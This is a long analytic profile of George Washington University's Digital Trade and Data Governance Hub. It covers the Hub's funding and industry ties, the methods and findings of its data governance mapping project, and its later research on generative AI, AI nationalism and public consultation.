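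Project grants are better suited to this sort of expansion than to upkeep. A foundation can announce that it has paid for 19 new countries, but it is harder to interest one in rechecking the laws of a country already covered, such as Bangladesh, every six months. Without regular checks, a comparison of laws quickly goes out of date.

The Koch and CIBER grant is the only one the CV describes as being for the Hub in general. If it started in 2020 and lasted three years, it ended in about 2023, the year TRAILS began. The CV lists no new grant to the Hub after 2023, so the Hub now appears to depend heavily on TRAILS.

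Research jobs at the Hub have come to follow the TRAILS timetable. The 2024 advert offered funding until 30 May 2025, one day before the end of TRAILS's second year. The 2026 post is also for a limited term. An undated *Research Associate* notice calls the Hub "part of" TRAILS, the federal institute. That overstates the relationship, since the Hub is four years older and belongs to the Elliott School, but the notice does show that the salary came from TRAILS.

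TRAILS money continued in 2025 and 2026. *Lost in Translation*, from October 2025, credits the TRAILS award in a footnote, and the mid-2026 advert is for a researcher who will support the Hub's TRAILS work. By September 2025 the government had committed $17.2 million of the $20 million to the institute as a whole, up from an initial $2.25 million, according to *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a page on HigherGov, which tracks federal spending. The University of Maryland's page lists only $7.6 million awarded so far, probably an older figure.

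TRAILS awarded $1.5 million in seed grants, which are small awards for new ideas, in 2024, $750,000 in 2025 and $515,000 in 2026. Deputy director David Broniatowski said the institute was gradually moving towards longer-term investment in projects that had already shown promise, according to *GW Researchers Receive New Grants to Study Applications of Trustworthy AI*, an August 2026 Hatchet story that TRAILS reprinted. That shift could favour an established programme like the Hub. The federal award ends on 31 May 2028, and unless the government renews it, the Hub will need another source of salaries by then.

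### Ties to industry and to its critics

A sceptic could point to several business connections. A vice president of CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, is on the board. Matthew Reisman, one of the two visiting scholars, worked in government affairs at Microsoft. Mastercard, which moves payment data across borders, helped pay for the mapping project. The Omidyar Network has a seat on the board and is also a funder, though it is not a trade group.

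On 8 November 2023 the XR Association, which represents makers of virtual and augmented reality products, released a white paper on extended reality (XR) that it had written with the Hub. *Reality Check: Why the U.S. Government Should Nurture XR Development* compares policy in China, South Korea, the EU and elsewhere. The paper raises the most direct question about industry influence on the Hub's work, because the association's members stand to benefit from the government support that the title calls for.

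The notice on the Hub's site doesn't name a funder for the work, and Aaronson's CV lists no grant from the association. The association may have paid nothing, or the CV may omit the payment. Either way, the paper is best read as joint advocacy with an interested party. In March 2024 Aaronson and Zable made a similar case in a CIGI paper that called for Canada to give XR more attention and funding. That makes it more likely that they believed the argument, but they may have been reusing work they had done with the association.

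The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub also lists Public Citizen, the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, the digital-rights group Public Knowledge and the Committee to Protect Journalists as collaborators. Public Citizen and the software association SIIA, another collaborator, took opposite sides over the US reversal of 2023. Aaronson sided with the industry, but had been arguing for binding rules on data flows since before the Hub opened, so the agreement is weak evidence of industry influence.

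The funders are a mixed group too. Koch is best known for supporting free-market scholarship and Ford for supporting social justice, so they have no obvious reason to want the same conclusions. This variety gives some protection against funders' influence, but variety over the years helps less if one funder pays for most of the work at any given time.

There is no evidence that a funder changed any of the Hub's findings, and some of the work would have been awkward for its backers. The mapping project is a fair test, since Mastercard might want more countries to sign trade agreements that protect data flows. One of the 26 indicators gives credit for such agreements, but others give credit for privacy laws, the right to move one's data elsewhere and protection from automated decisions, all of which can cost a data-heavy company money. Aaronson and colleagues admit to a possible bias towards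 human rights and public participation.

The TRAILS work is similar. TRAILS is funded by the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the US Commerce Department. In work funded by TRAILS, Aaronson and Moreno criticised another Commerce Department agency for failing to respond to public comments on AI. They also wrote that the companies supplying AI have "significant political influence due to their economic power", a claim that CCIA would probably not have made. They state in a footnote that the opinions are their own and not necessarily those of the National Science Foundation.

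Funders probably have more effect on what the Hub studies than on what it concludes. A director who has to cover a researcher's salary will look for topics that donors already want to support. Foundations paid for the mapping project, then for webinars and a conference on AI, and TRAILS now pays for research on AI governance. Aaronson was already interested in these subjects, but at a centre with one or two researchers, taking on a funded project usually delays other work.

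## How its work moved from data flows to AI

AI was a small part of the Hub's agenda almost from the start. Aaronson's CV lists a 2018 essay, *Data Minefield*, on how AI was pushing governments to rethink trade in data. In November 2019, five months after its first public panel, the Hub listed a private briefing on export controls for the Senate AI Caucus, a group of senators interested in AI. A closed session on AI standards followed in February 2020.

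Two of the Hub's webinars that spring were also about AI. On 21 May, three speakers compared how governments were trying to make their countries competitive in AI. At the time, about 32 governments had plans or incentives for it. The 4 June webinar covered the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Hub asked whether such principles should become an international system of rules.

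These four events covered AI as a trade issue, focusing on export controls, standards and competition between countries. The data that developers use to train AI became a main subject only later.

### How the mapping project scores a country

The mapping project made AI a regular part of the Hub's research. In 2021, four of the project's 26 indicators covered AI or automated decisions: an AI strategy, an AI ethics framework, a right to protection from automated decisions, and support for the OECD principles. The Hub was tracking AI policy in 51 countries and the EU about a year before ChatGPT appeared.

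Aaronson and colleagues grouped the indicators under six attributes. The team later rearranged them, as the Hub's description of its dataset shows, but kept the total at 26. The table's last column gives the points that one indicator adds to a country's overall score.

| Attribute | Example of an indicator | Number of indicators, 2021 → later | Points per indicator, 2021 → later |
|---|---|---|---|
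| Strategic | AI strategy | 4 → 4 | 4.2 → 4.2 |
| Regulatory | Personal data protection law | 5 → 5 | 3.3 → 3.3 |
| Responsible | Data charter | 4 → 5 | 4.2 → 3.3 |
| Structural | Open data portal | 5 → 4 | 3.3 → 4.2 |
| Participatory | Public consultation | 4 → 3 | 4.2 → 5.6 |
| International | Trade agreement with binding rules on data flows | 4 → 5 | 4.2 → 3.3 |

In 2021, for example, Australia scored 75 out of 100 on the "responsible" attribute, which covers ethics and human rights, because it met three of the four indicators. It had an ethics framework for public-sector data, an AI ethics framework, and a trust framework for digital identity. It lacked a data charter, which The GW Hatchet described as a formal statement that a government recognises its responsibility to uphold data governance principles.

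The team then averaged the six attribute scores. Australia scored 84.2 overall, so its other five attributes must have averaged 86. A charter would have raised its "responsible" score to 100 and its overall score to 88.3, just behind the United Kingdom's 89.2.

Some indicators count more than others because the attributes have equal weight but contain different numbers of indicators. In 2021 a data charter was worth more than a data protection law, which is hard to defend because only the law is binding. The United States ranked 18th with 57.5 points. A federal privacy law alone would have added 3.3 points and left it outside the top 16.

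In the later version, the highest-weighted indicators are the three on public participation. A new one, worth 5.6 points, records whether a government responds to the comments it receives. This weighting fits Aaronson's long-standing interest in whom policymakers listen to, but another team could reasonably have chosen different weights.

By July 2022 the project covered 68 countries and the EU, according to George Washington University's *Data Governance Mapping Project Finds Most Countries Struggle to Govern Data* (2022). That was two fewer countries than the Hub had planned. The Hub now says it created the metric in 2019 for all 68 countries, but its first report dates the metric to 2021, when it covered a smaller sample of countries.

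### What the project found

In 2021, most governments in the sample had older data governance tools, such as freedom of information laws (92 percent) and open data portals (85 percent). An AI strategy was in place in 71 percent, but only 16 governments had an AI ethics framework, so many were planning to promote AI before they had set out how to use it responsibly.

Rich countries generally scored best, though there were exceptions, notably the United States. In 2021, Brazil was the only country in the top 16 that was not high-income, while Iran, Ethiopia and Bangladesh were at the bottom. In their second-year report, *Global Data Governance Mapping Project*, Struett, Zable and Aaronson found that poorer countries tended to focus on laws and institutions and do less about strategy and ethics.

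The fourth report came out in June 2024. According to George Washington University's *New Report Finds the U.S. Has A Lot of Catching Up* (2024), 42 percent of the sample, or about 29 governments, had responsible AI initiatives. Six had adopted them in 2023, according to *Data Governance Mapping Project Year 4* (2024), Aaronson's email announcing the report. Most governments had asked for public comment on data policy, but only four had listened and responded.

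The university also said that the United Kingdom, Australia, Germany, France and New Zealand had led for four years in a row. This does not match the first report, in which the Netherlands came fourth and New Zealand sixth, though the team may have revised the early scores.

Aaronson and colleagues warned readers not to treat the scores as a ranking of quality or effectiveness. The indicators can't show whether an ethics framework is "anything more than bluster", or whether officials change a policy after reading comments. A zero means only that the researchers found no evidence, and a government may have a policy that is hard to find online.

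The publicity has been less careful. The first report itself listed the top 16 countries, and the 2024 press release gave a top ten and said the United States "ranks poorly". The scores are most useful as a checklist. A Kenyan official can see from them that Kenya has a data protection law but no law making government data open by default. The scores don't show whether Kenyans' data is safer than Australians'.

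### Whether it is the only such map

The Hub has often described itself as the only organisation in the world that maps the governance of personal, public and proprietary data at home and internationally. The World Bank's Global Data Regulation Diagnostic is the clearest challenge to that claim. *Mapping Data Governance Legal Frameworks Around the World* (Chen, 2021) describes how the Diagnostic assessed the laws of 80 countries using 37 questions on personal data, other data, public and private data sharing, cybersecurity, e-commerce and cross-border transfers.

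The diagnostic examines laws in more depth than the Hub's project does. Lawyers completed most of the questionnaires, which covered what the laws contained as well as whether they existed. On average, countries had adopted 41 percent of the good practices for protecting data and 47 percent of those for enabling its use. The Bank gave no overall country scores, to avoid creating a ranking.

The Hub counts strategies, ethical guidelines, public consultations and membership of international agreements as well as laws. But it says it covers proprietary data only "indirectly", through rules on automated decisions, which is a large gap in a project that claims to map all three types of data. The Hub knew of the World Bank's work, because its first report thanks two members of the team behind the Bank report for which Chen wrote the paper.

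The Global Data Barometer (2022) also compares how countries manage data for the public good. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Global Data Barometer data governance module* (2022) lists subjects including data protection, open data and emerging rules for data sharing. According to The Living Library's *The Global Data Barometer 2nd edition*, the second edition covers 43 countries, mainly in Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa, and also looks at readiness for AI.

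So "only" is too strong, but the Hub's combination of subjects is unusual, and it repeated the exercise for four years. The Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, Sweden, finds the data useful enough to include in its collection of country datasets.

### The turn to generative AI in 2023

In 2023, the Hub turned to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In an undated newsletter from about then, the Hub said that it had completed the third year of mapping and was "moving on to some new areas of research". It said Struett would study how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might affect data governance, and Aaronson would examine how India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the EU were responding to chatbots.

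In June 2023, Aaronson's *Barron's* commentary *How to Regulate AI?* called data "the key ingredient for every type of AI". Aaronson wanted Congress to pass a national privacy law and reconsider the legality of web scraping, the use of software to copy material from websites in bulk. Aaronson also thought the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies disclose, should write rules about the data behind AI. Aaronson's (2023) working paper, *Data Dysphoria*, followed in August. The Hub raised money that year for a conference on generative AI. It also held one on extended reality, a smaller part of its work.

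The Hub began researching AI policy before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Zable and Aaronson used data from October 2022 to study public participation in national AI strategies. In another paper, Aaronson used records from August 2022 to check whether governments had evaluated their AI programmes, and found evaluations for four of 814. The OECD replied that many of the programmes were only two or three years old, but Aaronson noted that some had begun decades earlier.

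TRAILS, an institute housed at the University of Maryland and GW, gave this work a longer-term base. Aaronson's slides, *The Data Governance Gaps*, describe its mission as a more accountable, inclusive and participatory approach to AI. The institute runs training, meetings and research to help users understand AI and take part in governing it. Aaronson directs its research on data and AI governance, according to TRAILS. The Hub was already studying AI and public participation, so TRAILS probably expanded this research more than it redirected it.

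### The case for governing AI through its data

*Data Disquiet* (Aaronson, 2024), a CIGI paper from March, makes the fullest argument for linking data rules to AI. It explains that developers build large language models from two pools of data. One is proprietary data that the developer creates, collects or buys. The other is scraped from the web and may include personal information and copyrighted work taken without consent. Outsiders rarely learn exactly what is in either pool.

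As with the bus app, governments usually govern this material by type. Nobody is responsible for the whole mixture or for checking whether it is accurate, complete and representative. Aaronson calls this approach "piecemeal" and wants governments to give developers incentives to disclose where their data came from and how they filtered it.

Scraping crosses borders, so a country can't govern it alone, and most existing rules on cross-border data flows are in trade agreements. In a November 2024 essay, *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI*, Aaronson (2024) added that barriers to data flows would leave developers with less representative data. The July 2024 text of the WTO e-commerce talks included language on personal data but no binding commitment to free data flows, and it did not mention AI.

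The aims of better data and more control over it can conflict, however. Training data will be less complete if artists and patients can refuse to let developers use their work or records, but consent means little if developers can take everything. The same tension between openness and control appears in *Data Is Different*, and disclosure doesn't remove it.

Aaronson says China has done the most to connect data rules with generative AI. It requires developers to use lawful sources, obtain consent for personal data, and improve the truthfulness and diversity of training data. But the value of a truthfulness rule depends on who judges what is true, and a government that censors the press could use the rule to censor chatbots.

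A more basic objection is that many risks come from what an AI system can do and how people use it. *Data Disquiet* itself opens with an example. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer they could claim a reduced fare after travelling, but the airline then refused to pay. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot said and ordered a partial refund, which it could do without examining the training data.

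In other cases, better data could increase the risk of harm. A model trained on accurate, complete and representative computer code might be very good at finding security flaws, which would help criminals as well as defenders. Governments would then need to consider testing, access and monitoring, because rules on where the code came from would do little to prevent misuse.

Data rules can still limit some of a model's dangerous abilities. For example, a developer could exclude research on making viruses more infectious from the training data. Like Aaronson, the legal scholar Julie Cohen thinks governments have neglected the subject. She writes in *Public Utility for What?* that American and European efforts have concentrated on models and their uses, although some of generative AI's most stubborn problems involve datasets. Aaronson's case is strong for privacy, copyright and some kinds of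 error and bias, but much weaker for misuse or for a system that behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

### AI nationalism

Aaronson's work on AI nationalism applies the older argument about digital protectionism to a new industry. The September 2024 paper *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* distinguishes policies that advance a country's own AI from AI nationalism, which it defines as policies that hamper the production or trade of foreign AI, "with or without direct intent". For example, a government might limit rivals' access to data, capital, expertise or computing power, or write regulations that suit local firms. Aaronson warns that such policies could backfire and divide the world into "AI haves and have nots", according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's summary.

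Subsidies for a national AI laboratory would be acceptable under this distinction, but a ban on exporting AI chips to a rival would not. A strict privacy law is harder to classify. It might stop foreign developers from using local data, so Aaronson's definition of AI nationalism could cover it even if the legislature only wanted to protect patients. The definition has a weakness similar to one Aaronson had described in 2016, when Washington seemed to call foreign policies protectionist whatever their aim.

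The phrase is older than Aaronson's paper, and Aaronson's November essay cites a 2018 work by Hogarth for it. Aaronson contributed ideas from trade policy, including the "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies in the title of a June 2025 article in the *Journal of World Trade*. In another commentary, Aaronson compared AI to steel. Governments once supported domestic steelmakers for growth and security, and Aaronson feared that large public investments in AI could likewise lead to overcapacity.

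### Public comments on AI

The research on public participation grew more directly out of the mapping project. Zable and Aaronson used its sample of 68 countries and the EU for their study of AI strategies. They found that 43 governments had a strategy, 18 had tried to involve citizens in writing it, and 13 had issued an open invitation to comment. Only four could show that the comments had helped shape the final text.

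*Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) examined a public consultation on the risks and benefits of open AI models, which developers release for others to use and modify. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, ran the consultation at President Biden's request. Aaronson reviewed the comments and the official response and found the dialogue dysfunctional, according to George Washington University's *The US Government's Response to Public Comment on AI* (2025).

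About 300 people took part, roughly one American in a million, and they were not representative of the people the models might affect. The agency concluded that open models generally posed only marginal extra risks but that the government should monitor them.

The lack of a proper response is a better criticism of the consultation than the low turnout, because people who commented couldn't tell whether anyone had considered their arguments. Low turnout alone doesn't prove that the consultation failed. Few people have a view on how developers should release AI models, and officials may learn more from a handful of specialists than from thousands of form letters.

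Aaronson and Moreno extended the research beyond one country in *Public Concerns About AI Are Getting Lost in Translation*, a comparison of Australia, Colombia and the United States that CIGI published in December 2025. They chose governments from different regions that acknowledged and published the comments they received. They could identify 846 respondents, about two for every million inhabitants. Since these governments were more open than those that publish nothing, the results elsewhere may well be worse, but three cases can't establish how common the problem is.

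Canada was not among the three because, for privacy reasons, it does not publish comments. The Hub later posted spreadsheets for a Canadian study titled *Are Public Concerns about AI Falling on Deaf Ears in Canada?*, and in May 2026 CIGI published Aaronson and Moreno's *Meaningful Engagement: Lessons from Canada and Other Democracies*. Its title suggests a move from recording failed consultations to recommending better ones.

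The papers on chatbots shift the focus from governments to companies. Aaronson and Moreno wrote *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?*, and Aaronson followed it with *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, which appeared in the Balsillie School's paper series on 25 February 2026. Aaronson had worked on corporate responsibility long before the Hub existed.

The research still covers trade. In December 2025 Aaronson published a CIGI paper on the WTO's assessment of AI and trade, and is now studying competitiveness in AI-enabled manufacturing, among other projects.

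### The Hub in 2026

George Washington University's profile of Aaronson lists work up to May 2026. It still says that Aaronson directs both the Hub and the Institute for International Science and Technology Policy, and that the Hub is "currently updating" its metric to reflect AI's effects on data governance.

That update has taken a long time. In its *Data Governance Mapping Consultation*, the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub asks which indicators it should add or drop to show what kinds of data governance help as developers create, test and deploy AI. It also asks whether the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, one of the original indicators, is still needed. Aaronson (2025) circulated the request on 17 March 2025, and more than a year later the profile still described the work as under way. The team had hoped to update its analysis every year, but the last full report is from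 June 2024.

The Hub's public programme seems to have slowed too. In 2022 George Washington University said the Hub held monthly webinars. Neither the Hub's events page nor the university's calendar page for it lists any events, but both pages are undated. The Hub's home page advertises an event on digital sovereignty in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa but gives no date, and the newest publication on the page is from December 2024.

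The home page may be out of date, since Aaronson went on to publish several papers in 2025 and 2026. The latest dated evidence of activity is the May 2026 paper and the mid-2026 advert for a researcher, so it is unclear how active the Hub was later that year.
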